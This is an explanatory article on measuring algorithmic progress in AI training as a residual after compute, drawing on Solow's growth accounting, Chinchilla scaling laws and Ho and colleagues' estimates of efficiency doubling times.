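# Estimating Algorithmic Progress in AI as a Residual After Compute

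## The growth-accounting idea and how it carries over to AI training

Algorithmic progress in AI is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. It covers new model architectures, better training procedures and, in most usage, better selection of training data. Performance also improves through growth in training compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Analysts can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it processed. They cannot measure the quality of a model's algorithms as directly, because many small changes separate one generation of models from the next and developers publish only some of them. Analysts therefore usually measure how much performance improved, subtract the improvement that the additional compute alone would have produced, and attribute the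 remainder to algorithms.

Economists have long estimated technological change in the same way. They call the method growth accounting and the remainder the residual.

### Solow's residual

The economist Robert Solow gave the method its standard form in "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function" (1957). He treated a country's output Q as a technology term A multiplied by a function F of two inputs, capital K and hours worked H:

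Q = A × F(K, H)

A rise in A means that the same machines and the same hours yield more output. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns the product into a sum of growth rates:

growth of Q = growth of A + (elasticity of capital × growth of K) + (elasticity of labour × growth of H)

An elasticity is the percentage rise in output that follows a one percent rise in an input while the other input stays constant. National statistics contain series for output, capital and hours. Given the two elasticities, we can find the growth of A by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Suppose that output grows by 4% a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, with elasticities of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. The inputs account for 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 percentage points of growth, and the residual is 2.4 points. The residual includes all growth that the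 two input series don't account for, whether it comes from new technology, better management or errors in the data.

The elasticities came from labour's and capital's shares of national income, so no one had to estimate them from the growth data. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of university lecture notes, lists two assumptions behind this step. The first is that firms pay each input its marginal product. A profit-maximising firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until the last hour of work adds as much to revenue as it costs in wages, and when all firms do this, labour's share of national income equals its elasticity. The second is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, so the two elasticities add up to one. If wages make up 70% of income, the elasticities are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital.

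Economists had found a large residual before Solow. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of the field, traces the idea to work from 1937 and describes the economists of the 1950s as rediscovering it. A residual gives a rate of progress but doesn't identify what produced it. The same history notes that Solow's growth model took the growth of A as given, although he knew that technical change may itself respond to economic forces.

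In Solow's equation, A multiplies the whole production function. Economists call this neutral technical change because an improvement raises the marginal products of capital and labour in the same proportion. Technical change is factor-augmenting when an improvement has the same effect as a larger supply of one input. A labour-augmenting improvement enters as F(K, A × H), so doubling the workforce's productivity, A, has the same effect on output as doubling its hours, H.

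Estimates for AI generally take the factor-augmenting form, with compute as the main augmented input. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tested this choice in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They modelled the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and allowed better methods to act like an increase in either compute or data. The estimated yearly improvement term was 0.159 for compute and 0.019 for data, with the data term statistically indistinguishable from zero. At least for image classification, most of the measured progress was therefore compute-augmenting.

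### From factor shares to scaling laws

For a language model, the usual measure of output is its loss: the average error in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word), where lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of the inputs to training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the one that most later work takes as its reference point. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. The formula goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results:

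L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the D term is the loss added by training for a finite time on a finite sample of text. These two terms sum to the reducible loss.

Two of the letters clash with the notation of growth accounting, where A is the level of technology and β will serve as the exponent on compute. It helps to rename the fitted constants:

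L = E + a/N^p + b/D^d

Training compute links the two inputs. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations for every training token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass that adjusts the model, which gives C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore buy a larger model or more training data, but has to give up some of one for the other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra of the best choice. Substitute C/(6N) for D, differentiate the loss with respect to N, and set the result to zero. This leaves the condition

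p × a/N^p = d × b/D^d

In other words, at the best split one percent more parameters and one percent more data reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving the condition makes N proportional to C^(d/(p+d)) and D proportional to C^(p/(p+d)). When these go back into the formula, both terms turn out to shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss becomes a single power of compute:

L − E = k × C^(−β), where β = pd/(p + d) and k is a constant

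The compute exponent β, the AI counterpart of Solow's elasticity, is the percentage by which reducible loss falls when compute rises by one percent. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, p = 0.339 and d = 0.285, give a β of about 0.155, so doubling compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss.

Analysts can't infer this exponent from spending on compute, because laboratories buy chips and electricity at known prices but nobody sells reductions in loss. There is also no equivalent of constant returns to fix the sum of p and d. Analysts therefore have to fit the exponent to training runs, and the fit can be wrong even when the formula is sound.

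*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 Chinchilla paper, using the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and fitted the same formula again. The new fit gave p = 0.348 and d = 0.366, with an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The results differed mainly because the original optimisation routine had stopped before it converged, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The reconstruction adds some noise, since the colour scale limits each loss value to a precision of about 0.01. Still, the new fit describes the points better. It implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used, while the original fit implied about 70. The refit raises the compute exponent from about 0.155 to about 0.178,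 a 15% increase from the same formula and underlying experiments.

Researchers are also still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) puts the Chinchilla sum inside a different overall function and gets exactly the same split between parameters and data. This match is of limited help for growth accounting because the residual depends on how fast the loss falls as the budget grows, and two formulas can give the same best split at every budget but different rates of decline.

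AI researchers have one advantage over economists, because loss and FLOP are separate physical measurements that no accounting identity relates. Critics of aggregate production functions have objected that output equals wages plus profits by definition, so economists may learn nothing about technology from a good statistical fit.

### Compute as the unit of efficiency

Solow could express technology as a multiple of output because output had a common unit, with statisticians adding up cars and haircuts by their prices. AI capability has no natural unit of this kind, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in detail in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Researchers report accuracy on one task, a game rating on another and loss on a third, and there is no common measure of difficulty across tasks. Even on a single scale, equal steps are not always equally hard. Moving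 from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder than moving from 89% to 94%.

Hernandez and Brown held performance constant and measured the compute needed to reach it, much as computer scientists compare sorting algorithms by the number of operations each needs to sort the same list. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classification model, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. This measurement does not depend on the scale used for performance. Replacing accuracy with its logarithm, or with any other increasing function of it, does not change how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same level.

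Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the idea into a general yardstick, the compute-equivalent gain. They used it for techniques that improve a model after its main training, but the steps apply to any improvement:

1. Train a model with compute C and the old method, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the new method, and record the higher performance.
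3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

One case that Davidson and colleagues examine is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on several tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimate that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the compute, which tends to improve performance broadly. The gain also depends on the baseline model family and the scale of the comparison.

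*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single number for the gain gives the value of f at only one amount of compute, so it fully describes the improvement only if f is constant.

If the gain is a single number, it can serve as a measure of technology. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the factor by which current methods cut the compute needed for a given performance, relative to the methods of some base year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines A as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. In its simple illustration, the training needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year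 on average.

Effective compute is efficiency multiplied by physical compute, A × C. It is the amount of compute that base-year methods would have needed to do equally well. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation, Anson Ho plots capability against training compute as a rising line. A better algorithm shifts the line to the left, and the length of the shift is the efficiency gain. Ho notes that drawing the old and new lines as parallel is a simplification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that compute in notable training runs has grown around 4.5x a year since 2010 and that efficiency improves roughly 3x a year. Growth factors multiply, so effective compute rises by more than 10x a year.

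With these definitions, each term in Solow's account has a counterpart.

| Growth accounting | AI training |
|---|---|
| Output (real GDP) | Performance, here the fall in reducible loss |
| Capital and labour | Parameters and data, combined into training compute C |
| Output elasticities | Compute exponent β |
| Factor shares as the source of the elasticities | Scaling laws fitted to training runs |
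| Technology A, which multiplies output | Algorithmic efficiency A, which multiplies compute |
| Growth of A as the residual | Growth of algorithmic efficiency as the residual |

### The identity and its sensitivity to the exponent

Replacing compute with effective compute in the scaling law gives

L − E = k × (A × C)^(−β)

This step assumes the multiplicative form, in which performance depends only on the product of A and C, and some experiments on language models have cast doubt on it. Taking logarithms gives

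ln(L − E) = ln k − β ln A − β ln C

Now let τ be the yearly fall in the logarithm of reducible loss, g the yearly growth of log compute and r the yearly growth of log efficiency. Differentiating with respect to time yields τ = βr + βg, and rearranging gives

r = τ/β − g

The ratio τ/β is the growth rate of effective compute that would explain the observed fall in loss. Subtracting the growth rate of physical compute leaves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. All three rates are in natural logarithms, so a quantity growing at rate r multiplies by e^r each year.

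The same relation appears in regressions that include both compute and the calendar year. The year coefficient measures the improvement at constant compute, which is βr, so dividing it by the compute coefficient gives r. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for image classification were 0.159 for the year and 0.154 for compute, a ratio of about 1.03, or 2.8x a year. Both coefficients are imprecise, with intervals of 0.028 to 0.212 for the year and 0.075 to 0.229 for compute. Their headline result, that the compute requirement halves every nine months, has a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, do the same division separately for parameters and data.

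Solow's residual is in units of output, and the equivalent here would be τ − βg, the part of the fall in loss that compute does not explain. Dividing this remainder by β, a step with no parallel in Solow's calculation, converts it into units of compute. Because β is small, the division magnifies any error.

In a hypothetical example, reducible loss falls by 0.10 log units a year, or about 10%, while training compute grows 4x a year, so g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Three nearby values of the exponent then lead to very different conclusions about algorithmic progress.

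| Compute exponent β | τ/β | Growth of effective compute | Growth of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 12.2x a year | 3.0x a year |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 7.4x a year | 1.8x a year |
| 0.06 | 1.67 | 5.3x a year | 1.3x a year |

All three rows use the same data on loss and compute. An analyst who uses an exponent of 0.04 will report that algorithms contributed nearly as much as compute, while one who uses 0.06 will report that algorithms added little. These exponents are lower than the Chinchilla value, as one would expect from a fit that leaves out E, because the fixed part of the loss then makes every percentage change smaller.

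The amplification follows from the identity, in which τ/β equals r + g, the growth of effective compute. A small proportional error in β shifts τ/β by the same proportion in the opposite direction. In the middle row, r + g is 2.0 and r is only 0.61, so a 1% error in β produces an error of about 3.3% in r. The amplification increases as compute grows faster relative to algorithms. In the economy described earlier, by contrast, replacing the elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.4 and 0.6 moves the residual only from 2.4 to 2.2 points, because the inputs grow by a few percent a year and nothing is divided by a small exponent. An error in g matters less than one in β, since it changes r by the same amount in the opposite direction. If compute grew 5x and the analyst recorded 4x, the estimate of yearly efficiency growth would be too high by a factor of 1.25.

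The irreducible loss E also affects the residual, through τ. The two Chinchilla fits show how much this can matter in a realistic case. In a hypothetical year, the loss of the best models falls from 2.00 to 1.95 while physical compute grows 4x. With the original fit (E = 1.69, β = 0.155), reducible loss falls from 0.307 to 0.257, so τ is about 0.18 and effective compute grows only 3.2x. Because this is less than the growth in physical compute, the residual implies that algorithms became worse, with efficiency falling to 0.8 times its previous level. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.82, β = 0.178), reducible loss falls from 0.183 to 0.133, so τ is about 0.32, effective compute grows 6.0x, and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5. The higher exponent alone would have lowered the residual, but the higher irreducible loss raises τ enough to turn the decline in efficiency into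 an improvement.

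## Fitting the residual to language-model loss

The Chinchilla exponents come from experiments in which one team used the same methods throughout, so the results contain no algorithmic progress. Estimating a residual also requires data on how loss fell as methods improved. To estimate the exponents and the rate of progress together, Ho and colleagues collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the calendar date.

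The method came from image classification. Erdil and Besiroglu used an existing dataset of 124 image classifiers and modelled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one in effective compute and one in effective data. A shortage of either input therefore limits accuracy even when the other is plentiful. They assumed a constant yearly rate of progress because the dataset was too small and too concentrated in later years to support the less restrictive option of a separate rate for each year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore caution that their result does not show that progress was steady. They used the performance reported in each model's original paper rather than that of later re-implementations, partly because modern software libraries may improve an old design's performance without anyone noticing.

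### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 language models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. Each model had results on at least one of three standard text collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older corpus of English text. Papers usually report these results as perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

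The equation requires a model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. About 231 models had all four, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. Slightly more than half are older designs, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text one token at a time. The rest are transformers, the architecture that has dominated language modelling since its introduction in 2017. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers with many similar models don't skew the fit. It also excludes models that look up text in an external store, were compressed after training or learned from a larger model's outputs, since these probably scale differently.

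### Effective parameters and effective data

The starting point is the Chinchilla formula, L = E + a/N^p + b/D^d. Ho and colleagues replace parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with calendar time:

N_eff = N × e^(r_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(r_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and r_N and r_D are constant growth rates. If r_N were 0.1, a model with 100 million parameters would do as well as a model with about 110 million parameters built by the methods of a year earlier. Substituting both quantities into the formula gives

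L = E + (a/N^p) × e^(−u × t) + (b/D^d) × e^(−v × t), where u = p × r_N and v = d × r_D

The regression estimates the exponents p and d and the yearly coefficients u and v. Dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rates r_N and r_D. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute is roughly 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate r = r_N + r_D.

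An equation with compute as its only input, such as the identity r = τ/β − g, assumes that developers always divide compute between parameters and data in the best way. In the dataset, however, the ratio of parameters to tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude. A compute-only equation would treat a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. When Ho and colleagues fitted this version, it gave a compute exponent of 0.004 and an efficiency doubling time of one to five months, which they considered implausible.

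### Choosing among 90 specifications

Even with separate terms for parameters and data, the equation can take several forms. Each text collection might need its own constants a and b, exponents or rate of progress, and better methods might improve the use of parameters, data or both. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 versions of the equation, each with six strengths of regularisation, and compared the resulting 90 specifications. Regularisation is a penalty that limits overfitting by pulling coefficients towards zero.

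They scored the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which involves removing one language model from the dataset, fitting the equation to the others, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. The specification they call model 10, which has separate constants and rates of progress for each text collection, had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0485. They preferred model 7, in which only the constants a and b differ between collections, because its error was almost the same, at 0.0486, it has fewer parameters, and it yields one rate of progress instead of three. On held-out data, its predictions account for roughly 91% of the variation (an R² of about 0.91).

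Model 7 omits the irreducible loss, E, because the data did not give plausible estimates of it. As a check, Ho and colleagues added E back and found that the doubling time of efficiency hardly changed. But their estimate of E for WikiText-103 was zero to three decimal places, although the true value must be positive. The check therefore doesn't test how the doubling time would change at a realistic value of E.

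### Working out the doubling time

The published coefficients of model 7 are enough to reproduce the main result. Brackets contain 95% intervals. A quantity that grows at rate r per year doubles in ln 2 / r years.

| | Scaling exponent | Yearly coefficient | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.059 | 11.8 years |
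| Data | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 | 0.77 years |
| Compute | – | – | 0.059 + 0.90 = 0.96 | 0.72 years |

The last figure is about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounding can explain most of the difference, since coefficients rounded to three decimal places are consistent with 8.4 to 9.0 months. The reported figure is also the median of 100 bootstrap fits, each on a random resample of the dataset, so it need not equal the value calculated from the point estimates. A doubling time of 8.4 months means efficiency grows 2.7x a year, and the interval corresponds to growth of 1.8x to 6.3x a year.

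Adding the two growth rates treats a gain in effective parameters as interchangeable with an equal gain in effective data. This holds when compute is split optimally between parameters and data, but not for a model far from that split. Ho and colleagues therefore also calculated how much the loss falls when an optimally divided compute budget doubles, and found that algorithmic progress takes 8.6 months to produce the same fall.

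Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero, because both intervals in the table include it. The combined rate is significant, however, with the sum of the two coefficients positive in 95.2% of 1,000 bootstrap resamples. The coefficients are negatively correlated across resamples, so a high value for progress in the use of data comes with a low or negative value for progress in the use of parameters. The dataset shows fairly clearly that newer models reach lower loss than their size and data predict, but it contains little information about how much of that improvement belongs to each term. The table is therefore not evidence that parameter efficiency took 12 years to double while data efficiency took nine months.

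Even if the equation gave a reliable estimate of progress in the use of data, it could not separate the effect of cleaner or more informative text from the effect of methods that learn more from each token. Both reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

The exponents are far lower than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is due to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of this range the Chinchilla curve has nearly the same slope as an earlier scaling law with much smaller exponents. They summarise their fit as loss falling roughly as C^(−1/20). The formula for the compute exponent at the best split gives a smaller exponent, about 0.025.

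### Sensitivity to the data and their definition

Several changes to the analysis leave the median near eight months. Pooling the ten best specifications gives 7.8 months, adjusting for vocabulary size gives 8.0, and modelling the correlation between results from the same paper gives 8.1. The pooled estimate has a much wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months, because it also reflects disagreement between specifications.

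The definition of training data matters more. The main analysis counts the tokens in the training dataset, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted every token processed in training, including repeats. Early language models often made many passes over a small dataset, sometimes 100 or more. When Ho and colleagues counted all processed tokens and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the median fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9. When they instead assumed a single pass for those models, the median was 9.1 months.

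Ho and colleagues reviewed the dataset again, corrected errors and revised their estimates for the 2024 NeurIPS version of the paper. The median for model 7 fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 14.8. Most of this revision comes from a fall in the data exponent from 0.040 to 0.030. The yearly coefficient for data rose only from 0.036 to 0.038, but its ratio to the exponent rose from 0.90 to about 1.27. Ho and colleagues also changed how they pooled specifications, and the new pooled median is 7.5 months. The estimate in the published abstract, that compute requirements halve about every eight months with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, reflects this wider range of specifications.

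Changes in how researchers test models could also look like algorithmic progress. Using fragments of words instead of whole words as tokens can lower perplexity by about 30% without any other change to the model. Such a switch happened around the time of GPT-2 and may exaggerate progress from then on. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which they consider too much for changes in evaluation to explain. Their view is plausible for the average over the whole period, but a one-time fall of 30% would equal more than three years of progress at that rate. Models also came to use longer stretches of preceding text, and Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that the resulting yearly fall in loss is 10% to 60% of the fall from algorithmic progress. Whether this counts as an error depends partly on the definition of algorithmic progress, since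 better algorithms made long contexts practical.

Researchers also tended to introduce new methods and larger training runs at the same time, which leaves a regression little basis for separating their effects. The estimates could be biased if developers choose their compute budgets in response to better methods. The dataset has few observations before 2017 and cannot show year-to-year changes in the rate of progress, but Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found slightly faster progress after most of these dates and much faster progress only after the start of 2017, which they do not regard as strong evidence of an acceleration.

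### The extrapolation to 22,000x

Ho and colleagues compound the yearly rate to calculate that, between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress in training improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This is the best-known number in the paper. They start in 2014 because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute was published that year. Some later papers give the period as 2012–2023, which is the span of the whole dataset.

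Over the same period, physical training compute grew about a million-fold. Together with algorithmic progress, this increased effective compute about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 58% of this growth and algorithms for 42%.

Compounding over nine years makes the result extremely sensitive to the doubling time. The 22,000x figure corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.5 months. Other estimates from the two versions of the paper lead to very different totals:

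| Doubling time | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|
| 14.3 months (upper end of the original 95% interval) | about 190x |
| 8.4 months (original median for model 7) | about 7,400x |
| 7.5 months (revised pooled median) | about 22,000x |
| 6.1 months (revised median for model 7) | about 210,000x |
| 4.5 months (lower end of the original 95% interval) | about 17 million x |

Ho and colleagues describe the extrapolation as naive and warn that their dataset contains no directly observed gain of 22,000x, or even of 10,000x. To observe a 22,000x gain, they would need an old model trained with 22,000 times as much compute as a recent model of equal performance. Early researchers did not train models on that much compute, so the absence of such a pair doesn't refute the figure, but it does mean that the figure rests on the fitted equation rather than a comparison between actual models.

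The data allow direct comparisons only over shorter periods and smaller gains. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the performance of three well-known models with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. These rates are broadly compatible with the regression, but each depends on a handful of models and on the choice of reference model.

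Another reason for the warning is that some innovations may lose their value as models grow, and some recent ones may help little or not at all in small models. For example, in the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data gave a saving over the previous rule of 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 and 4x at the scale of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They later lowered these estimates to 1.25x and 1.6x. They say that their work offers no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Later researchers have run training experiments on this question.

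### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

A doubling time measures how fast efficiency grew, but not how much of the performance improvement came from algorithms. That share depends on which cause we add first. Suppose better algorithms alone would lower a model's perplexity from 100 to 80, more compute alone would lower it to 50, and both together would lower it to 40. Algorithms then account for 20 points of the 60-point drop if we add them first, but only 10 if we add compute first.

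Erdil and Besiroglu addressed this problem with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. In the example, algorithms receive 15 of the 60 points, or 25%, and compute receives 75%. When they applied the method to pairs of well-known image classifiers, algorithms accounted for between 25% and 70% of the gain in accuracy. The share was highest from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, when the training data did not grow. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

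Ho and colleagues applied the same method to four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, how efficiently models use parameters, and how efficiently they use data. The table adds the first two as scaling and the last two as algorithms.

| Pair of language models | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
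| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Across all pairs, scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the fall in perplexity and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share due to algorithms falls over time, as it did for image classification. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because spending on compute accelerated, especially after GPT-2. They found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after 2018, which would also have lowered the share.

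These percentages depend on model 7's assumption that algorithms improve only with the calendar date. The 21% for the step from the LSTM to the transformer represents progress at the average rate over the two years between their publication dates. It would have been the same if the transformer had been another LSTM of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. The algorithmic share of the step to GPT-2 is only 5%, partly because little time separates the two models.

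### The contribution of the transformer

To measure the effect of the transformer architecture, Ho and colleagues added a constant factor that multiplies predicted loss only for transformers. The fit implies that a transformer has 4.6% lower reducible loss than another architecture with the same parameter count, data and date, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

Ho and colleagues then calculated how much extra compute the older architectures would need for an equal reduction in loss. The median compute-equivalent gain is 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Because the compute exponent is so small, a loss reduction of less than 5% is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute. With the exponent of 0.025 implied by model 7, a 4.6% reduction equals about 1.9 natural-log units of compute, or a factor of six to seven. Dividing by such a small exponent also makes the interval wide. After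 the data review, they put the gain at 9.6x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 34.5x.

On a logarithmic scale, 7.2x is about a fifth of the 22,000x total, or nearly two years of average progress. The true contribution could be larger, because transformers make better use of long contexts than recurrent networks do and the analysis does not control for context length. If the transformer also made it practical to train on far more compute, part of the gain that the Shapley analysis attributes to scaling depended on the new architecture.

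The original calculation gives 7.2x at 10^25 FLOP, roughly the budget of the largest models at the time, and 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP. The estimate changes little over a thousandfold range of compute because the equation uses the same scaling exponents for transformers and older architectures.

### Specifications with changing exponents

Three of the 15 versions relax the assumption that the exponents are the same for all architectures and constant over time. Model 13 uses different exponents for transformers than for other architectures. Model 14 lets the exponents change over time and allows no other form of progress, while model 15 combines changing exponents with the growth in effective parameters and data. Ho and colleagues report that these alternatives typically reach an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out data, compared with about 0.91 for model 7.

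Ho and colleagues kept the exponents fixed for two reasons. In model 15, nearly all the estimated progress came from growth in effective parameters and data. Model 14, in which progress comes only through changing exponents, had an error of about 0.063 on held-out results, about as bad as equations with no algorithmic progress. They concluded that progress through changing exponents had been negligible.

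The case for model 7 on predictive accuracy weakened after the data review. In the first version of the paper, model 7's lowest error was 0.0486, equal to model 15's to four decimal places and slightly below model 13's 0.0501. With the corrected data, Ho and colleagues report lowest errors of 0.0468 for model 7, 0.0461 for model 15 and 0.0438 for model 13.

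## Estimating the residual from benchmark scores and prices

Researchers can use loss to measure output only if they test every model on the same text and account for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study used published results for the same few text collections, but companies rarely publish such results for the models they now sell. Loss also doesn't reflect most of the effect of post-training. In this stage, which follows the main training run (pre-training), developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article.

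Later studies therefore mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage correct. A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on a test of research-level mathematics, although GPT-2 is far more capable, and nearly all recent models do very well on easy tests of common sense. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years or even months, so no single benchmark can show a long trend.

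### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

To get around this problem, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that one number, S, describes a model's capability on every benchmark, and that each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope:

benchmark score = σ(slope × (S − difficulty))

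Here σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is high when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, because scores then climb from low to high over a small range of capability.

Models with results on several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, the fit places the second higher on the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they provide few links. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45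 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so this steady rise doesn't come from an assumption about either.

A single capability score leaves out differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Developers may also train for the benchmarks they expect to report, and the resulting gains would look like algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading laboratories report and from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced gaps of similar size.

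### From capability to efficiency

The next step relates capability to training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

In this equation k is the rise in capability for each natural-log unit of compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Neither letter has the meaning it had in the loss formulas. Suppose that b rises by Δb in a year. A new model with compute C₁ matches an old one with compute C₀ when k × ln C₁ + b + Δb = k × ln C₀ + b, which gives

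C₀/C₁ = exp(Δb/k)

This is again a residual. Frontier capability rises by k × g + Δb a year, where g is the annual increase in log compute and k replaces β. The capability scale's arbitrary unit cancels in the ratio Δb/k because it multiplies both terms equally. The result does depend on the assumption that capability is linear in log compute. Hernandez and Brown did not need this assumption because they compared compute at equal accuracy.

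Ho, Denain and colleagues separate the effect of compute from that of better methods by estimating k within families of models that share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. They found enough results for three families, all from Meta and each with four models. They then calculate b for every model and measure how fast it rises among the most capable models at each date, excluding those distilled from larger models.

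For the first LLaMA family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30 a year. The ratio Δb/k is 1.67, and e^1.67 is about 5.3, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold each year. For LLaMA 2, k is 0.20 and Δb is 0.26, which gives a ratio of 1.30 and a 3.7-fold fall each year. The table compares these calculations with the published results, which are rounded.

| Source of k | k | Δb per year | exp(Δb/k) | Published yearly gain |
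|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 5x (95% interval 2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.7 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 28 | 20x (7x to 50x) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 5.9 | 6x (1x to 50x across families) |

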